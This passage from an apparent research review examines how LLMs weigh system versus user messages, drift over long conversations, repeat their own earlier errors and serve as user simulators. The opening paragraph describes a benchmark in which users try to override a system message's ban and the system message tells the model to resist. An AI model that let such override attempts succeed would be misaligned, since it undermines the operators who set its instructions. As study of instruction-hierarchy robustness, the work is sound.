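Other recent results look better for system messages. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), 32 model configurations followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases on average. A typical system message bans a word, and the user then asks the model to say it. Some system messages also tell the model to ignore attempts to override the ban. McCauley and colleagues didn't swap the instructions between roles, so we can't tell from this result how much the role label contributed.

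### Descriptions and rules without a conflict

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) took 50 demographic descriptions of the user, such as Christian, socialist or union leader, and put each in either the system or the user message. They then asked six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write about each group.

A second program scored how negative each text was. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when the user belongs to group $i$ and the model describes group $j$, their measure of bias is

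$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij},$$

averaged over all the described groups. A high value means that the model's account of a group depends heavily on whom it is talking to. The average was higher with the description in the system message for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini showed practically none (−0.003).

In one example, when the system message identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists serve to maintain an unequal status quo. When the user message gave that information instead, the model wrote that centrists draw ideas from both left and right.

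Neumann and colleagues also asked the models to rank four cases for scarce resources, such as donated organs. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the system message identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered an organ transplant question in a caricature of Black American speech and ranked the cases A, C, B, D. When the user message gave the identity, it answered in standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D. Only B and C changed places, so five of the six pairs kept their order and tau is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Across all the scenarios, in five of the six models, explicit descriptions moved rankings further from those given without a description when they were in the system message than when they were in the user message.

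However, the two messages were worded differently. The user message contained only "I am" and the description. The system message told the model whom it was talking to and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could easily produce the socialist view of centrists by itself. Some replies began as though the model itself had the identity, with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition".

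*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though with rules instead of descriptions. Eliav put an identical block of 10 to 160 rules for an essay either in the system message or, with the system message left empty, at the start of the user message. The rules covered things like length, the first word and forbidden words. With 160 rules, moving them from the system message to the user message raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed by 8.7 points. One Qwen model did better with the rules in the user message, another did slightly worse, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. The role label and its markers can evidently matter even when no instructions conflict, but neither role has a general advantage.

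### Templates without a system slot

Some chat templates have nowhere to put a system message. Gemma 3 27B is a fairly recent example. According to Balp-Straffon and colleagues, its template joins the system text to the user's turn. In the notation used earlier for Gemma 4, the model receives

$$B\,\text{user}\,s\,u_1\,E\quad B\,\text{model}$$

where $s$ is the system text and $u_1$ is the user's first message. The application still has two messages in its list, but the model gets one user turn. The newer families in these experiments (Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss) all have a separate slot for system or developer text.

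Moving an instruction from the system message to the start of the user message changes almost nothing in Gemma 3's input, so any large difference in the replies would probably be noise or a fault in the experiment. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured a label effect of 2 points for this model, which is consistent with this.

Gemma 3 has no system role, so a low score on a test of system messages doesn't mean that it received a system label and failed to follow it. An average over many models can also hide the difference between models that received a system label and models that didn't. Gemma 2 has no system role either, so Lu and colleagues presumably gave it personas as user text.

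Other templates limit what researchers can test. Qwen 3.5's rejects a system message that isn't first, so Laddha and colleagues couldn't test one placed later. Anyone comparing models needs to check the final string as well as the list of messages.

### Label, position and repetition

Let $W(r, q)$ be how often a piece of text gets its way in role $r$ at position $q$. The usual comparison between a system message and a late user message has two parts:

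$$\begin{aligned}
W(\text{system}, \text{early}) - W(\text{user}, \text{late}) ={}& [W(\text{system}, \text{early}) - W(\text{user}, \text{early})] \\
&+ [W(\text{user}, \text{early}) - W(\text{user}, \text{late})].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label, and the second is the effect of position. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured both with Qwen3.5-27B. Ni gave the model multiple-choice questions it almost always got right, and added a note recommending a wrong answer. The note went at the end of the system message, at the top of the user message, or after the answer options.

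The system label lowered the error rate slightly in both cases, by 3.4 points when the note only named the wrong answer and by 5.6 points when it also included a false argument. Placing the note early lowered the error rate by 7.8 points in the first case but raised it by 27.3 points in the second. A researcher who compared only the system message with the end of the user message would therefore find that the system message produced an error rate about 11 points lower in the first case and about 22 points higher in the second.

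Here too, the wording mattered more than the label. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant raised errors by about 10 points when the note gave no argument and about 25 points when it did. Ni tested only one model, and the results may not apply to instructions because the notes were advice.

The studies by Ni and by Laddha and colleagues separate label from position most fully of those above, apart from the problem with tool definitions. Eliav keeps the position nearly the same but doesn't vary it separately. Balp-Straffon and colleagues control for order but not for the split into two messages. Geng and colleagues don't separate label from position in their main test, and Neumann and colleagues change the wording as well.

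None of these experiments tests repetition over a long conversation. An application normally resends both the system message and the first user message on every call, so resending alone doesn't give the system message an advantage. A difference arises if the application deletes old turns and keeps the system message, or if it copies an instruction into every new user message. After ten turns, the copied instruction appears ten times, with the latest copy close to the end of the conversation, while an instruction that appears only in the system message gets further from the end with each turn. The experiments mostly score a single reply to a short prompt, so they can't show which arrangement works better for an agent that runs for hours.

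### What this means for the three views

The ranking view best fits models trained to rank instructions. gpt-oss gives developer messages extra weight, especially when they come last. Qwen 3 behaves more as if all messages had equal authority and the latest one took precedence, which is how OpenAI's *Model Spec* settles conflicts between messages of equal authority. When instructions don't conflict, the ranking view predicts almost no difference between roles, which is fairly close to the small, inconsistent differences Eliav found.

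The results suggest that position matters, but that earlier text does not always have more influence. Wang and colleagues trained a model that favoured text near the start. Qwen 3 tends to favour the first of two lines within a message but the later of two messages. In Ni's experiment, which position had more influence depended on whether the note contained an argument.

The strong label effect in gpt-oss is also hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' finding that, in this family of models, the perceived role of a text depended mostly on its style rather than its label. Perhaps style dominates when a passage clearly sounds like a user or an assistant, and the label has more influence when the text is a short command that could come from anyone.

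The persona view predicts that an instruction's effect depends mainly on what it implies. The effects of named sources in Ni's experiment fit this prediction. So do the replies in which Neumann's models adopted the user's identity, because developers often use the system message to describe a character. A direct test would move Neumann's entire system text, unchanged, to the start of the user message. If Claude still described centrists as a socialist would, the wording would be the cause, not the system role.

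## What a model takes from its own earlier turns

Experiments that move an instruction between roles mostly score a single reply. In a longer conversation, the model also conditions on its own earlier replies. The model sampled each of these at random from many possible replies, but each is a fixed part of the input on every later call.

Suppose the museum chatbot wrongly answers that Vermeer painted *The Night Watch*, and the visitor asks what else he painted. The most probable reply is now a list of Vermeer's paintings. People in ordinary text usually stand by what they just said, so a model trained on such text tends to build on the mistake. Style and commitments can also persist. Three long replies with headings make a fourth more likely, and an early guess about what the user wants can shape the rest of the conversation. On the persona view, each reply is also evidence about what kind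 of character is speaking, so a careless answer makes a careless Assistant somewhat more probable.

### Real conversations with a shorter history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on their earlier replies in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They took 350 real conversations about subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing from two collections of chatbot logs. Each conversation had five to ten rounds. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek) answered every user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history reply with the full-history one for quality and staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

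The table shows for how many of the four models a reduced history was comparable to the full one, by the researchers' statistical criterion.

| What the model sees before the latest message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
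| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries worked best, often better than the full replies, and made the new replies about 25% shorter. In one conversation, a user asked two questions in a row about RMSProp, a method for training neural networks. With the full history, the model wrote a second answer of 11,153 characters that mostly answered the first question again. With summaries, it answered the new question in 3,754 characters.

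Models can work without so much of the history partly because people often change the subject. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the later user messages and found that 36.4% were self-contained. For example, one user asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and a model can often act on that without seeing its previous answer.

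In the main experiment, the replies in the history came from the logs, so most of them weren't written by the model under test. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies, DeepSeek's model and gpt-oss-20b gave better answers with placeholders than with the full text, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with the full text.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, inventions and habits of style that spread from earlier replies into later ones. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method that draws complicated data as a flat map on which similar items cluster together. The code measured similarity with a setting called "jaccard", which suited UMAP and the user's data. Two turns later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to another method for drawing such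 maps. GPT-5.2 rewrote the code but kept the setting, which according to Huang and colleagues doesn't work with the t-SNE software the code called. When the model saw placeholders instead of its earlier replies, it wrote new code without the setting. The judge gave the code with the setting 3 out of 10 and the code without it 8.

Factual errors can spread in the same way. Qwen3-4B wrote a paper on child narrators that wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that mentioned neither novel and asked for an abstract, and the model's abstract mentioned both.

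Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies for pollution. It found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%), and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one such reply. The most common kind, with 39 cases, was a reply that followed the content or style of an earlier answer instead of the latest instruction. Incorrect code accounted for 30 cases and invented facts for 27.

They then replaced the earlier replies in these 96 cases with random text or code of the same length and regenerated the answers. Claude no longer found any pollution. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", treating the random text as its own.

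This shows that a long history alone doesn't produce these errors. But it is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests, because random text contains no relevant mistake to repeat. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had tried again with the same history.

### The same task in one message or several

Real conversations are hard to score because each one is different, so *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 tasks whose answers could already be scored and split each task into pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, the target and finally the melting. Another model, GPT-4o mini,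 played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and mentions only in a later turn that 8 melt every hour. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours. It then has to give up that answer and work out that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

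Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Every model did worse on every kind of task when it got the task in pieces, one at a time, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 out of 100 in elementary mathematics and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that got all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

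Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and measured the gap between good and bad runs. If $S$ is the set of scores for a task, their measure of unreliability is

$$U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Unreliability is the gap between a model's 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores. When the pieces came one at a time, average unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%. So the models could often still do the task, but they were much more likely to go wrong.

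Laban and colleagues think the models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too much on those first attempts. The replies also get longer, which adds more assumptions, and models tend to neglect information from the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra thinking.

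This explanation fits the loss of reliability well, because an unlucky first reply stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. If random sampling is the problem, setting the temperature to zero should help, since it removes nearly all the randomness from the choice of each token. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when the whole task came in one message, but unreliability stayed at around 30 when the task came in pieces, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Tiny differences remain at this setting, and they can grow over the several turns of a conversation.

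Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information, on four of the six kinds of task:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

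The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows, because in both the latest user message contains everything the model needs. The models still score 14 to 18 points lower in the last row, and the main difference is the earlier conversation. That conversation includes the user's partial messages as well as the model's replies, so this result doesn't show how much harm the replies do by themselves.

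Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants, and they report that a method aimed at these misreadings reduces the loss considerably. The two explanations are compatible, since later replies can build on a misreading in the first.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Models improved most at Python programming, where some lost only 10% to 20%. Laban suspects that losses in real use could be larger, because the simulated user never changes its mind.

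### When earlier replies help

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of the model's earlier replies from that of the user's messages. They first ran Laban's split tasks on five models. All five lost points, with losses ranging from 13.7 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. They then replayed 2,973 of the conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

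Removing all of the model's earlier replies raised the average score by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling other software but fell by 13.3 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts contained work worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points overall. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures.

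To check whether length mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On a sample of 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.8 points with the long replacements and 6.9 with the short ones, so the difference came from the content of the replies rather than their length.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements (57.6%) changed nothing, and 10.8% made things worse. A reply's distance from the end was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped, so an application can't simply delete the oldest replies. These figures probably include some luck, since the researchers had about six chances to find an improvement in each conversation. When they repeated 60 of the largest changes twice, only 43 went in the same direction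 all three times.

Sometimes a user's message makes no sense without an earlier reply. Huang and colleagues describe a user who asked for references and then complained that the second one wasn't working. The model can't replace that reference unless the list is in its context. About a third of the later messages in their data referred back to something without giving concrete feedback, although some of these referred to the user's own earlier messages.

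In one experiment, a small classifier decided at each turn whether to keep the full replies. This preserved over 99% of the performance but still used 87% of the tokens, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which replies matter. One-sentence summaries saved far more tokens.

A longer history can also give a model a better idea of what the user needs. In *PASK* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help without being asked, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12. Smaller models mostly got worse over conversations of up to 60 turns, and GPT-5 Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3.

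### How system instructions weaken

A growing conversation can also weaken the influence of a system message. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system messages and let them talk for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. To test whether the first copy was still following its instruction in a given round, they replaced the latest user message with a question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and used a short program to check whether the answer was in French.

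The experiment tested Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 with 100 system messages. Both models followed their instructions noticeably less within the eight rounds. Llama 2 also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, an early sign of what researchers now call echoing.

The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the context has $t$ tokens, and the system message takes up the first $n$ tokens, then its share of the attention is

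$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}.$$

If every token got the same weight, a system message of 50 tokens would have a tenth of the attention after 500 tokens and a hundredth after 5,000. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system message's share hardly changed during a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues hypothesised that this drop makes the model follow the system message less closely, but they had shown only that the two decline together. They also found that strengthening the attention to the system message made the instructions last longer but somewhat reduced general performance.

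Later models follow instructions for longer, but the weakening hasn't gone away. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, as they played characters such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat for over 100 rounds. The system message described the character, though Gemma 3's template would have put this text in the first user turn. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations and asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe, in the other half. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions there.

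The models stayed in character less as both kinds of conversation went on, especially when the user asked for ordinary help. Their answers to personality questions reflected the character's traits less and became more like those of the same model without a character. They also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, which again brought them closer to the model without a character. None of the conversations came close to filling the context window, so the character description was still in it.

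The persona account explains this return to the default better than simple forgetting does. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when ordinary requests moved Qwen from its insider-trading broker persona back towards the Assistant. Each recipe in a slightly less vampiric voice then becomes part of the evidence the model uses for its next reply. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't replace the earlier replies, so the users' ordinary requests might account for the whole effect.

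Over a long conversation, models follow simple rules more reliably than they stay in character. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models follow a user's rules over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by up to 12% in three of the test's settings, including the one with a single rule given in the first turn. It was still fairly high at the end, and it recovered when the test reset the rules. The models had more trouble when new rules kept arriving than when they got all of them at once.

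Adding a user's rule to every prompt may help a model keep following it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user first asks for every reply to start with the letter r. An ordinary chatbot obeyed in turn 1 but not in turns 4 or 10, by which time thousands of tokens of its own replies had piled up after the rule. A system that stored the rule separately and added it to each prompt also failed in turn 4 but obeyed in turn 10. This is only one conversation, and the failure in turn 4 shows that having the rule in the prompt isn't always enough.

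### Errors in the model's own turn

A model could repeat an old mistake because it doesn't know any better. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two different places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3." is the start of the assistant's reply. The model can correct the mistake in either case. Tsui measured the difference as

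$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in assistant turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user message})}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's turn, but 20% of the time when it is in its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without step-by-step reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

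The models had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes, so Tsui looked for a cause in their training. Ordinary post-training data consists mostly of polished answers, and a typical example has no word like "wait" or "hold on" to introduce a correction. When Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason step by step had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they corrected mistakes slightly more often in their own turn than in the user's message.

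The experiment changes both who made the mistake and where the model has to correct it. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when it is in the assistant turn, the model has to interrupt an answer already under way. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the turn. A mistake in a completed reply from three turns earlier might be easier for the model to correct.

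Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separated the two cases. Pushing the activations towards the "user message" side made the models correct their own turn more often. With a very strong push, Llama sometimes wrote the header for a new assistant turn before its correction, as if its own words were a user message. This is better evidence that models use some internal signal of role than Mogford's experiment, in which pushing along a role probe's direction did not change a model's behaviour. The signal could again be partly about position.

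The 64.5% figure applies to mistakes that Tsui inserted, so it isn't the share of their own errors that models miss. When text containing mistakes the models had made and left uncorrected came from the user instead, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those mistakes. They may not have known how to fix the rest. More generally, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often judge a piece of work as safer or more correct when it is in their own turn than when a user presents it.

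### Influence without authority

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority, a rule that settles conflicts between instructions. But the model's earlier replies remain in the context and make some continuations more likely than others.

In the UMAP conversation, a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still copy the "jaccard" setting from the old code. The user's request for t-SNE was the latest instruction with any authority, and nothing in the conversation told the model to keep or remove that line. Other cases look more like a failure to follow the ranking. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on its answer about Python functions, it wrote another tutorial in the style of the first. The user's request should have determined the kind of reply, but the earlier answer had more influence.

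The rule also allows for cases where the model needs an earlier reply. If the user writes "keep your second plan but make it cheaper", the plan matters because the user has referred to it.

This matters more for agents than for chatbots, since an agent's own outputs can fill much of its context. A developer who wants an agent to check its work can present that work as input from outside. Tsui suggests passing one agent's output to another, so that a mistake in an assistant turn becomes a mistake in a user message. Some simulations similarly give an agent its past moves as a table instead of as a series of assistant turns.

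## Whether a model trained as the assistant can play the user

Testing an agent with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Researchers call this model a user simulator. Laban and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o mini to present their maths problems one piece at a time.

Such tests often use τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and an online shop. The simulator gets a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and the agent gets the company's policies and a set of tools for changing its database. When the conversation ends, a script checks whether the database is in the right state.

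The simulator is usually an ordinary chat model, and it still writes in the assistant slot. Its system message tells it to act as a customer, the agent's words arrive as user messages, and the customer's earlier lines stand in the history as assistant turns. If $s'$ is this system message, $u_t$ the customer's $t$-th message and $a_t$ the agent's reply to it, then

$$u_t \sim p(u \mid s', u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

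The agent's context contains the same messages with the labels swapped. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* gives a typical system message that includes the line "You are role-playing as a human USER". But post-training has taught the model to write thorough, helpful replies in the assistant slot, and a few lines of instructions may not undo that. Researchers call the tendency to keep behaving like an assistant "assistant bias".

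If simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, tests that use them will overstate how well agents perform. Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations, so an assistant could learn behaviour that suits simulated customers but not real ones.

### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the easiest. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

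| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something went wrong, people wrote things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators politely offered to try again with an email address. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

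To compare simulators on many such measures, Zhou and colleagues used the Dice coefficient. If $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the human one, it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

Identical values score 100. GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness and about 7 for short messages. Zhou and colleagues combined these scores with two others, for how often the agent succeeded and how the simulator rated it afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1.

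A smaller study had more mixed results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Simulated customers again used polite words such as "please" or "thank you" about twice as often as people did, in 39.2% of their messages against 19.9%. They also asked questions roughly twice as often. But the two groups wrote about the same number of words per message, so whether simulated customers write longer messages than people may depend on the model and the setting.

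Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. The agent's average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%, against 45.2% with the American participants. The gap was larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the Americans, but on tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8%. Some of the improvement on the failed tasks is probably an artefact of how they were chosen, because tasks picked for five failures in a row will tend to go better on any later attempt. The drop on the 60% tasks is harder to explain that way. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard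 American English (50.6%), a difference that can't be measured with a single simulated customer.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misread their instructions or followed only part of them, and a developer who tests with simulators will see less of this. The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 in that role raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of retail tasks.

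The people in both studies were also role-playing. They followed written instructions and had no parcel or money of their own at stake, so real customers may well be less patient than these figures suggest.

### Slipping back into the assistant's part

A model playing the user sometimes stops acting like one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,000 quiz questions. In one, the simulated user asks for the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved and offers four choices, including "beast" and "satellite". The assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it, but GPT-4o did so about 61% of the time, compared with only about 20% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

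Simulators also rarely end a conversation. Naous and colleagues told each model to produce a special marker once the user had what they wanted, and compared its timing with the points at which real users had left. They used the F1 score, which is 100 if a model marks every ending and nothing else. GPT-4o scored 1.4, and none of the prompted assistants scored above about 15. This also inflates agents' results, because a simulator that never ends the conversation gives a struggling agent as many attempts as it needs.

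### The user role vector

All these results come from the text that simulators write. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the user's role in the model's activations, mainly in Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model.

They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming, translation and small talk. Qwen wrote a one-paragraph reflection on each conversation from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. Jeong and colleagues repeated this with three wordings of the request, and another model threw out reflections that didn't represent the assigned side. They then recorded Qwen's activations at the first token of each reflection. If $D$ is the set of conversations and $h_\ell(d, \cdot)$ the activation at layer $\ell$ for conversation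 $d$, the user role vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \big( h_\ell(d, \text{user}) - h_\ell(d, \text{assistant}) \big).$$

Suppose a conversation is about congratulating a graduate. Both reflections concern graduates, so the topic largely cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of what is left. The difference that remains should be the role. (The reflections "from the user" were polished prose, so the vector can't simply have copied the way people type.)

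To steer the model, Jeong and colleagues added the vector back while it was writing:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token in the chosen layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the added vector is 30% as long as $h$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the assistant.

In the first test, Qwen wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 goals, with no instruction to sound like a person. Another model rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how few details they gave at once. At layer 11, steering towards the user with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the average from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering towards the assistant lowered it to 1.05. For the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the model steered towards the user wrote two short sentences asking for help. When steered towards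 the assistant, it wrote a paragraph about laying out the hardware, checking the pre-drilled holes and tightening the fasteners.

Steering at the most effective layers had a larger effect than asking the model to write like a real user. Thirty people also rated a sample of the requests, and steering raised the average rating from 2.23 to 3.77. However, stronger steering also made Qwen copy more of its wording from the stated goal, so the requests may be shorter partly because they repeat the task.

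The user role vector also points away from most traits expected of an assistant. Jeong and colleagues used the method behind the Assistant Axis to find directions for 20 such traits, and those for "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" were the most opposed to the vector. The opposition was consistent but fairly weak, and the directions for a few traits, including "patient" and "deferential", pointed slightly towards the vector.

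### Where steering fails

Jeong and colleagues then tested whether steering makes a simulator give up when a real person would. They used 735 conversations in which the user had stopped after eight exchanges. After each reply from the assistant, Qwen predicted whether the user would continue or leave. It predicted that the user would leave in 48% of conversations without steering and in 67% with steering at $\alpha = 0.3$.

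Steering at this strength didn't improve the timing. Qwen picked the correct exchange for the user to leave 4.4% of the time with and without steering, so the net increase in departures came entirely from users leaving too early. In about 15% of conversations, the steered model had the user leave after the first reply.

Steering also made Qwen worse at telling good conversations from bad ones. Without steering, the model predicted that users would leave in 27.0% of the conversations that had ended normally and 51.8% of those that had ended because of a mistake by the assistant. With steering, it predicted this in 56.0% and 68.5% of them, so the gap roughly halved.

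In the next test, the simulator played a confused student being tutored in maths. The table shows how often four behaviours appeared in the student's messages.

| Behaviour | Real students | Qwen, unsteered | Qwen, $\alpha = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

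Steering brought misunderstandings close to the real rate, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes and made the simulated student ask twice as many questions as real students do. Overall similarity to the real conversations rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and all of that gain came from writing style.

Steering also reduced the differences between simulated users. When Jeong and colleagues gave the simulator a profile of a particular student's writing style, the unsteered version most often expressed the profile best, while the version with $\alpha = 0.3$ came last in 38.4% of comparisons. This is unsurprising, because the steering vector averages over hundreds of users and so moves every simulated user towards the same typical one.

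Even without steering, the model's position along the user direction is related to how realistic a simulation is. Across 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations, the correlation between a higher position and similarity to the real student was 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. In another set of conversations, the simulator drifted away from the user end over successive turns, whichever of four user descriptions it had been given. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw characters fade in a similar way over long conversations. Here the character fades towards the assistant, the role that normally fills the slot.

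### Richer descriptions of the user

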